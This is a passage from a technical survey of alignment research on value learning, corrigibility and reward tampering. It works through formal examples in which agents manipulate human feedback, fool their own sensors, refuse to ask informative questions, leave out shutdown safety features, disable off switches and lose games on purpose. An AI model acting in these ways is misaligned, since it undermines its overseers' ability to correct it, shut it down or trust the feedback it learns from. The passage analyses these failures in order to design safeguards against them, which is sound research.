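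Scoring actions by later ratings removes that problem but can reward the agent for manipulating the ratings. Suppose an agent flags handwritten nines and treats people's corrections as evidence about its utility. If it could press a button that made people approve of every flag, pressing it would earn high scores. The designers could have the agent predict future corrections with a model that leaves out how its own actions affect people. The agent would then see no benefit in pressing the button, but only because its model was deliberately wrong.

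### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Hibbard was trying to prevent a different failure, in which an agent fools its own sensors. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.7 per step for honest work but could use the box to show itself a reward of 1. If P is its probability that such a box exists, trying to use it is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.7P + (1 − P). The agent should use the box once P is above about 0.77, and it can experiment to find out whether the box exists.

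Dewey's second rule doesn't prevent this if the fixed utility function depends only on what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with such a goal would use the box too.

Hibbard's solution is to make the agent's utility depend on its model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen, and this belief is what satisfies him. Until some step M, a training utility function motivates the agent to learn how its environment works. The agent then switches to a mature utility function, which scores states of the environment as the model represents them.

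The designers can't refer to parts of a model that doesn't exist yet. They write a description instead, for example that utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to find whatever in its model matches "John Smith" and "healthy". Since it can't be certain about the hidden state z of the environment, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = P(z₁|h)u(h, z₁) + P(z₂|h)u(h, z₂) + …

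In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. A coin toss sets s every fourth step, and s stays the same in between. The agent sees s through a sensor and has a delusion box that can make the sensor show anything. The agent's mature utility is 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of s, and 0 otherwise.

During training, the agent can discover that s and the sensor reading are different things. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, the reading returns to its old value, so something outside the sensor must have stored that value.

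After training, the agent can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its expected utility per step is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

The agent leaves the box off because with the box on it would have to guess every time, which would give it an expected utility of 0.5. If its utility had depended on predicting the sensor reading instead of s, it could have made the sensor show whatever it had predicted and gotten a perfect score of 1.

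The agent leaves the box off because it needs information, but it needs less than Hibbard's comparison suggests. One observation after each coin toss is enough, so it could delude itself on the other three steps and still get 0.875. In another of his examples, a hidden variable has a 0.01 probability of breaking its usual pattern at each step. The agent is then right 99% of the time with the box off and 50% of the time with it on, and even one step of delusion makes its estimates slightly worse. Hibbard acknowledges that in a perfectly predictable world, a fully trained agent would have no reason to keep observing, but he expects the real world to be unpredictable enough to give it one.

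Hibbard suggests that the agent might set M, the step at which it switches, by checking how accurate its predictions have become. This could give it a reason to delay. Suppose it scores each step by the utility function it has at that step, and expects 0.95 per step during training and 0.875 afterwards. It would then do better by delaying the switch for as long as possible. If the designers choose M in advance, the agent has a time-dependent utility function, like that of the medical program Protos, and gains nothing from delay.

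### Why Hibbard wants the utility function to evolve

Hibbard proves that an agent of this general type will not choose to change its utility function, which agrees with Omohundro's argument. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only if the change is strictly better according to its current utility function.

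Yet in his later book Hibbard writes that "evolving utility functions are a natural part of agent definitions". The two claims are compatible because he means updates that the designers build into the agent, which it cannot choose or refuse. He thinks the agent needs these updates for several reasons. As its model of the world improves, its idea of John Smith's health should improve too. It also has to mature from learning about its environment to acting in it. Finally, human values will change, and he asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

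Even with built-in updates, the agent might calculate that deleting the next update would score higher by its present utility function, just as Soares's agent might delete its learning mechanism. Hibbard's later version of the two-stage design reduces this danger by putting the stages in separate systems. The first observes people and builds a model of them but takes no actions, so it can't interfere with anything. Simpler programs each talk to one person, so that none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it.

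The second system chooses actions by showing possible futures to simulated people inside the model, asking them to rate each future from 0 to 1, and averaging the ratings. The simulated people have the values real people hold now. If the system used the values people would hold in each future, it could raise its score by operating on their brains to make them easy to please. Someone who would rate her life at 1 after the operation may rate that future at 0.1 today, and the system uses only today's rating.

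Hibbard also wants the system to relearn people's values regularly. Because it uses present ratings, the system has no reason to change people to get higher scores later. But each time it relearned their values, it would still adopt any changes its actions had accidentally caused.

### When the world model changes

In both designs, the utility function must be connected to the agent's model of the world, and improving the model can break that connection. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, with a utility function defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a moving atom, in which case it can no longer use its utility function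 to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes.

The agent might keep acting. In Soares's example, programmers train an agent to make diamond, which they identify as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent later becomes 99.9% sure of a model of physics that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. It finds no carbon atoms in that model, so every outcome there has a utility of 0. The agent therefore prefers a plan that would produce one gram of diamond if the old physics were true, which scores 0.001, to a plan that would really produce a tonne, which scores 0.

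De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The method searches for a mapping between the two models that lets each imitate the other as closely as possible. To test a mapping, we take a place in the new corridor, translate it into the old one, work out what a step to the right would do there, and translate the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see. De Blanc measured the differences with a standard formula for the distance between probability distributions, and had a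 computer adjust the mapping to make their total small.

In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one. The new second and fourth places matched the old second and third, and the new middle place was about half of each. The agent's utility in the new corridor is therefore 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the four old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

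The mapping preserves how the places are connected and what the agent can see from them, but not why the agent wanted to be at the right-hand end. If the designers had wanted it three steps from the left, it should now stand one place short of the end, and the translation would send it to the wrong place. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it requires too much computation for complicated ones.

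An agent could avoid the crisis by never giving up its original ontology. It would have to explain everything it saw in the old terms, for instance by treating quantum effects as strange behaviour of classical atoms. Its utility function would always apply, but if the old terms were too limited, its understanding of the world would get worse and worse.

### Do advanced agents need learned utilities?

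Since 2022, AI researchers have debated the broader conclusion that any advanced agent with a complicated goal will have to learn its utility function, because nobody could write one that keeps working. For example, the designers of an agent meant to fill the world with paperclips could write a function of what the agent observes. Paperclips would then count only while the agent was looking at them, so it might just keep looking at the ones it had. A new camera could also make the function meaningless. The designers could instead write a function of the agent's internal model, as Hibbard proposes. But they would have to understand in advance how a machine far more intelligent than themselves would represent paperclips, and the function would have to keep working whenever that representation changed. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules fix both the possible positions and what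 counts as winning.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches part of this conclusion from biology. It argues that no single utility function could replace the many mechanisms organisms use to judge what is good or bad for them, because these mechanisms evolved at different times and respond to different situations. Hibbard disagrees, since a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences. He accepts that people can't write down their own values. In one experiment, men chose between photographs of two women, and when the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, many men explained why they had preferred the one they had actually rejected. He still thinks machines could learn human values statistically, as they learned to translate languages after hand-written rules had failed. But if a person's many mechanisms produce incomplete or intransitive preferences,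 a learned utility function can't represent them exactly either.

Designers could correct a learned utility function by supplying more examples, and if it used the same kind of neural network as the rest of the agent, it might improve along with the agent's other abilities. But a powerful planner will find plans that the function overrates. If the function scores 999 plans correctly, none above 10, but gives a worthless plan 50, the agent will choose the worthless plan.

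An agent that maximises a mistaken utility function can be perfectly consistent and very capable. Such mistakes therefore need not make it behave incoherently, although some optimists expect that they will and that this would limit the damage it could do. For example, if its learned function came to depend only on its sensor readings, it could competently take control of its sensors, as Ring and Orseau's agents do.

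Programmers may also go on writing objectives by hand. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that a later generation of AI will learn from reward functions written in code, and that serious failures will result. Such an agent could still have a learned utility function, because the reward function is only used to train the agent.

Even if advanced agents must learn their utility functions, those functions need not keep changing. Designers could train a utility function on examples and then freeze it, after which the agent would have the usual reasons to protect it. But the agent's model of the world could still change, so the agent would need a way to carry its values over to the new model. De Blanc's corridor is a very small example of how to do that.

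## An agent that prefers not to ask which goal is right

Dewey's sandwich drone would give up something to find out where its customer was. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) shows how a similar agent could refuse such information even when it has to give up nothing to get it.

His example is based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. One candidate utility function gives 1 for every cake and the other gives 1 for every death. The agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can first ask its programmer which function is right, without losing any utility, and the answer will remove all doubt.

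### Judging the answer by today's values

Suppose the agent judges everything by its present mixture of the two functions. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" or "death" and will act on whichever it hears, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

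Dewey's rule avoids this mistake by scoring each future with the values the agent would hold in it. A cake is worth 1 after the answer "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 after the answer "death". Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

According to *Cake, or death!*, the blog post that introduced the example, an early formula for this kind of learning contained the mistake. The formula used the probability of each utility function given the agent's evidence and action, when it should have used the function's probability in the particular world that results.

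### Refusing an answer it expects

The corrected agent can still go wrong. Suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly split and it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5, so it deliberately avoids asking.

The agent may refuse to ask even when it is unsure what the answer will be. If the programmer will say "cake" with probability p, asking is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so the agent refuses to ask once p is above 0.75. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, and expected to hear "cake", asking would be worth 3 and it would give up to 1.5 in utility to get the answer. In both cases, it favours whichever values are easier to satisfy.

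The agent could also try to change the answer. Armstrong suggests that it might ask when the programmer is tired, or use leading questions. People also react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. The agent could ask about whichever case would produce the general principle it prefers.

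Armstrong compares the agent to a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie if he asked. Because he thinks taking it is wrong only once she forbids it, he takes it without asking. I. J. Good's result that free evidence is always worth looking at doesn't apply here because, as *The Value of Knowledge* points out, it assumes that making an observation doesn't affect the relevant facts. For the child, asking does affect them, since his mother's answer would make taking the cookie wrong.

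### Conservation of expected values

Armstrong's first remedy is a condition on how the agent learns. For every action a and every utility function u,

E[P(u is right | a)] = P(u is right)

so no action may change the probability that the agent expects to give any utility function. An answer can still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both answers equally likely beforehand. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It applies to values the rule that the traveller's beliefs about Bangkok obeyed, sometimes called conservation of expected evidence. In the simplest case, someone who knows what she will believe tomorrow should believe it today.

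Under this condition, an agent that is sure the programmer would say "cake" must already be sure that cake is right, so it will bake a cake whether or not it asks. If it is only 80% sure the programmer would say "cake", it must give cake a 0.8 probability of being right. Its best choice without asking is then to bake a cake, worth 0.8, since three deaths are worth only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it asks. The agent with evenly split values would have refused to ask, because it expected the same 1.4 from asking but 1.5 from not asking.

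A reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the problem disappears if we describe possible worlds more fully. Armstrong describes three worlds, in which the agent asks and hears "cake", asks and hears "death", or never asks. In the third, nothing determines which goal is right. If each world also included what the programmer would say if asked, the agent that expects "cake" would know it was in a world where cake is right.

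According to the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey remarked that well-behaved probabilities were enough to stop an agent from steering its own values. But the axioms of probability apply to each plan separately. If the agent plans to ask, the probability that cake is right is 1 both before and after the answer. If it plans not to ask, the probability is 0.5 throughout. Both plans obey the axioms, which don't require the probability to be the same under each plan, just as they don't require a fire to be equally likely whether or not someone lights a match. Dewey's remark holds if the right goal is a fact that the agent's actions can't affect, and the designers have to make sure of that.

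### When the right goal is the hard one

Even Armstrong's condition is not enough when a statement combines values with ordinary facts. Suppose either cake or death is easy to make and the other is hard, and the agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. Each is equally likely to be the easy one, and the agent will find out which before it acts. If it learns nothing about its values, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

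The agent also knows that if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the right goal is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. This doesn't violate the condition, because cake is equally likely to be easy or hard:

| Probability that cake is right | If cake is easy | If death is easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
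| The agent doesn't ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h:

E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h)

The two rows of the table must now agree in every column. If asking would rule out death in the case where death is easy, the agent must also rule it out in that case when it doesn't ask. Whether or not it asks, it will make one of the thing that is hard to make, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

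Readers of an earlier version, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, objected that this was just bad news, which rational agents have no reason to avoid. One gave the example of an action equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1. If a trusted person then says it is worth 0.1, the agent's expected utility falls from 0.55 to 0.1. Silencing the person would not have helped, because the action would have been worth 0.1 anyway. The objection is correct for an ordinary agent, but Armstrong's agent does gain by silencing the person, because its evidence rule gives it different values if it never hears the message.

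Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and says the condition may be too strong to be useful. He also notes that, as a side effect, such an agent wants to know its values only to make better decisions. Designers might want to give a new agent an extra desire to learn its values, but that desire would give it a reason to avoid anyone likely to make it less sure of what it had already learned.

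### Compensating an agent for a new utility function

Armstrong's alternative drops the probabilities. The agent has one utility function at a time, which its designers can replace. An agent would normally resist this, for the reasons Omohundro gave, so Armstrong's design compensates the agent for the change.

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before misbehaving. To prevent this, Armstrong would adjust the AI's utility function so that it doesn't mind whether anyone presses the detonator. Its designers could instead try to make it believe that nobody ever will, but Armstrong thinks it dangerous to give a powerful agent false beliefs.

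Suppose an agent's utility function u counts cakes, and its programmers may send a signal replacing u with v, which counts loaves of bread. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked)

If the agent expects to bake 3 loaves after the change, and would have expected to bake 10 cakes without it, its new utility is v − 3 + 10. On average this is 10, the same as if it had kept its old utility function, so it has no reason to block or cause the signal. After the change the 3 and the 10 are constants, so each extra loaf adds 1 to its utility, and the agent works as hard for bread as it did for cakes.

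Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply this to a robot at a concert. At the door, its job is to give wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later, it moves to the bar and gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are underage, and a third of those look older. One visitor in a hundred has to show ID to a human, and the robot loses 1 if that check reveals a mistake. It can expect about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. Compensation at the moment it moves to the bar cancels the reward it expects from serving drinks. The robot then has no reason to create customers while it is at the door, and it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

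Before the change, an indifferent agent acts as if the change will never happen. Suppose the baking agent can make 4 cakes today or wait for a better oven and make 6 tomorrow, and it knows the signal will arrive tonight. It waits, the signal switches its goal to bread, and it never bakes any cakes. This is Witsenhausen's assumed permanence, except that the agent knows its preferences won't last.

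### Why the agent may let the switch break

Compensation also removes the agent's reason to prepare for the change. If the agent scraps its bread tins and so expects to bake only 1 loaf, its utility after the change will be v − 1 + 10, which is still 10 on average. It would therefore scrap the tins for even the smallest gain in cakes.

This is the main objection that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raise in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The agent in their example has a normal utility function, a shutdown utility function that takes over if someone presses a button, and a compensation term like Armstrong's. It is about to write the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and could add a feature that stops the machines safely when someone presses the button. Suppose adding this feature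 lowers normal utility from 10 to 9.9, and shutdown utility is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a shutdown and 0 if they stop.

| | Utility if nobody presses the button | Shutdown utility | Compensation | Total if someone presses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop safely | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out, no matter how bad the result of a shutdown might be. It also would not use any resources to ensure that a successor, or a rewritten version of itself, still responded to the button.

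Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles. Armstrong concedes that his agent might not preserve the means of updating its values, and might build other agents that lack those means. He says it could even dismantle its off button for raw materials, so designers would need to add other safeguards.

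*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with an argument that the problem is hard to avoid. The right compensation changes with circumstances. If the agent judges its future only by today's compensation, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different amount, so it is dynamically inconsistent. If it takes the later compensation into account, that compensation makes up for any harm to the second utility function, as it does on the building site.

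Soares and colleagues found another failure, which they thought might be easier to fix. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation gives it the same 10 when the arm does press the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

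### Later attempts

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a fix by Jessica Taylor called causal indifference. The agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed", and prepares for both. Suppose it gives these cases weights of 0.1 and 0.9. On the building site, leaving out the safety feature scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91, and including it scores 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91, so the agent includes it. The agent has no reason to build the arm, because its plans can't affect the imagined setting of the button. But it also has no reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to press the button.

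In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to meet all the formal requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, with an agent that protects the main parts of its correction system. His proofs exclude hostile environments, where outside forces might break that system. He illustrates the basic problem with a simulated car factory whose agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production. Electric cars earn 1 both before and after the press, so the agent uses some of its capacity to lobby for a later press. If the reward for electric cars rises to exactly 2 after the press, the agent stops lobbying, and if it rises to 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman's design computes the right compensation when people press the button, so nobody has to guess it in advance. Four years later, Carey and Everitt still concluded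 that no algorithm satisfied all the criteria in *Corrigibility*.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. Hudson scores each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses an action and does not care about anything after that.

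In his example, an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but it can detour to a button that disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
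| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. In a simulation with two kinds of shutdown tile, Hudson wanted agents to disable the unauthorised kind and leave the authorised kind working. Agents trained with his method usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

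For machinery like that on the building site, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that won't accept updates, larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents, which he doesn't provide in general. His agent also has no reason to repair an update channel that breaks by itself, because its score is calculated as if it refuses every update. Hudson notes that it might disable the channel if doing so didn't lower its score, so he advises designers to make sure that it always does.

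## A child who can choose which parent to ask

Many researchers want agents to learn their reward functions from people, who can correct an agent when it exploits a mistake. But an agent that tries to earn reward while it learns can earn more by influencing people's feedback. Suppose an agent asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The agent then has a reason to tell the user the password.

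Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study which ways of learning allow this kind of manipulation. In their main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor. It asks one of its parents which to become, and that parent's answer decides. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function.

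A reward function here scores a complete history, as the sandwich drone's utility functions did. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as any rule that gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history h is complete. Under the child's rule, the banker function has a probability of 1 if the parent the child asked said "banker" and 0 if that parent said "doctor". The definition is broad enough to also include a rule under which the child writes "banker" on a piece of paper and then believes what the paper says.

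### Three sets of beliefs about the parents

There are four possible worlds, depending on what each parent would say if asked. The child's rule is the same in all of them, but whether the child can manipulate the result depends on how likely the child thinks each world is.

| What the child believes | Expected probability of "banker" if it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Learning process |
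|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't shift its result on average. Formally, the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the agent expects to end up with, must be the same whatever the agent does from any point on. With only two reward functions, we can just compare the expected probability of "banker". In the last row, this probability depends on which parent the child asks, so the child is choosing its own career. It asks its mother, because 10 is better than 1. Unriggability is essentially the condition Armstrong had earlier called conservation of expected ethics.

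Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter requirement. Each possible world μ must determine how probable each reward function is, regardless of what the agent does, and the agent's probabilities must come entirely from working out which world it is in:

P(R | h) = P(R | μ₁)P(μ₁ | h) + P(R | μ₂)P(μ₂ | h) + …

The child meets this requirement if the parents agree. Banker is the right career in one world and doctor in the other, and the child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

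If all four worlds are equally likely, the child doesn't meet the condition. In one of these worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother, it becomes certain that banker is right while this world is still possible, so banker must have a probability of 1 in this world. If it asks its father, the same reasoning gives doctor a probability of 1 there, and the two can't both be right. The child's choice of parent can't make banker more likely on average, but it decides the child's career whenever the parents disagree.

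### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can do a lot of damage even when its learning process is unriggable. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. After heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that after heads it would play white but get 1 if black wins.

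Heads and tails are equally likely, so the agent has a 0.5 probability of ending up wanting white to win whether or not it swaps the goals, which makes the process unriggable. But after a swap the agent always wants its opponent to win, which is much easier to arrange. If it wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99, so it will swap the goals and then lose on purpose.

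### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because under such a process the agent's probabilities for reward functions are just beliefs about which world it is in. Like the traveller waiting to hear about Bangkok, the agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

The converse is true only in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. Both assign the same probabilities to observations and give the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. But the counterpart may require a larger set of possible worlds, including some that the designers would consider impossible.

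The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost. Suppose the ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has the same chance of hearing each answer as it did when all four worlds were equally likely. But there are now only two worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the child's choice of parent doesn't affect the answer.

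We can tell a similar story about the chess player, in which swapping the goals also turns the coin over. In one world, the right goal is always for white to win. If the agent leaves the goals alone, the coin lands heads, and it plays white and tries to win. If it swaps them, the coin lands tails, and it plays black and helps white by losing. In the other world, black should always win. The agent would see the same things there, and losing on purpose would be the right thing to do. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with an unriggable process will behave well, because the story that justifies its behaviour may be false.

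New information can also make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose the child thinks all four worlds are equally likely, then reads its father's diary and becomes 90% sure that he would say "doctor". Asking him is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while asking its mother is still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child has a reason to avoid asking its father. The process was unriggable only because the two parents happened to be equally likely to say "banker", and most new information would make those probabilities unequal. If the child read the ghost's diary instead, its expectations about both parents would change equally. The same would be true of the father's diary if the parents had agreed on an answer in advance.

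### Worse by every reward function

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother lowers its reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
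| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father gives a higher reward under both reward functions. But the child will have the banker function if it asks its mother and the doctor function if it asks its father. It therefore compares the banker reward for asking its mother, 9, with the doctor reward for asking its father, 1, and asks its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does this. Roughly, a plan that is certain to beat another by every reward function also beats it by any average of them, and under an unriggable process the agent can't change the average by choosing a different plan.

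They also prove that any riggable process can be relabelled into one that causes this kind of loss. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the rule that connects histories to them. (It must also preserve mixtures, so that an equal mix of two functions becomes an equal mix of their replacements.) For example, the original child could ask either parent without a penalty, so it loses nothing by asking its mother. If we relabel the process by subtracting 1 from both reward functions whenever the child asks her, it does lose. Whether an agent with a riggable process harms itself depends on the particular reward functions, and designers who let an agent learn its reward function usually don't know in advance what it will learn.

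### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that function, so the process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can put in one that is easy to maximise. The designers can make this second process uninfluenceable by telling the agent to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put in its own message, but that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

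In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the right reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, the right career is the one she would name, whether or not the child asks her. It may still talk to its father, but only to find out what its mother would say.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his version, people write down their values and hide them in an envelope, and the agent tries to work out what they wrote. The agent has a reason to study people closely but gains nothing by changing their minds, because they have already written down their values.

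Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair, which adds corrections to the reward functions so that their average no longer depends on what the agent does. This can produce strange goals. Suppose the child can either read a careers leaflet that always recommends banking or ask its father, who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". If reading the leaflet is the default, the leaflet still gives the child the banker function after the repair, but the father's answers give it different functions than before. "Doctor" gives it an equal mix of the two reward functions, and "banker" gives it 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. These average to the banker function, which matches the leaflet. But a child whose father says "banker" would get more reward by doing badly according to the doctor function.

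### Experiments in a small grid

To test these ideas, Armstrong and colleagues built a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts one step from some money to the north and one step from a stethoscope to the south. Its father is one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it hears settles its reward function. Reaching the money earns 10 if banker is the right career, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if doctor is the right career, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until it asks, the agent gives each career a probability of 0.5.

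They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the mother, and they treated her answer as correct when scoring both. The agents learned by Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of how much reward each move will lead to in each situation and corrects it after every attempt. Each setup ran 1,000 times. These are the values of the best policies:

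| What the parents would say | Standard agent's choice | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
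| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first test, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which takes one step. The standard agent takes five steps because it asks her first, since its rule makes banker certain only after the mother has answered. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the standard agent loses 0.4 in reward by asking a question whose answer it already knows.

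In the second test, the standard agent makes the opposite mistake, which resembles the refusal to ask in Armstrong's cake-or-death example. If it asked its father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split between the careers, so the money seems to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It takes the money even though it could predict that both parents would say "doctor".

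In the third test, the agent is equally likely to hear either answer from either parent, so it asks the father, who is nearer. It scores itself 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But the mother disagrees with the father half the time, and the agent then gets −0.3 by her standard, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

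The result of the third test depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father as the default, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. The second test is stronger evidence against the standard agent, because both parents say "doctor" and the agent is wrong whichever parent is the default. Even a simple agent can fail in these ways. The learning problem has only 36 states, and a basic trial-and-error method was enough to find the manipulative policies.

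### Asking the fool

Everitt and Hutter study the same problem with diagrams of cause and effect. Arrows in such a diagram might run from the agent's actions to the feedback it gets from people, and from the feedback to its rewards. A path like this from an action to a reward may give the agent a reason to control whatever lies along it. They call this a tampering incentive. But if every path from the feedback to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and Hutter look for designs that remove the paths that create tampering incentives.

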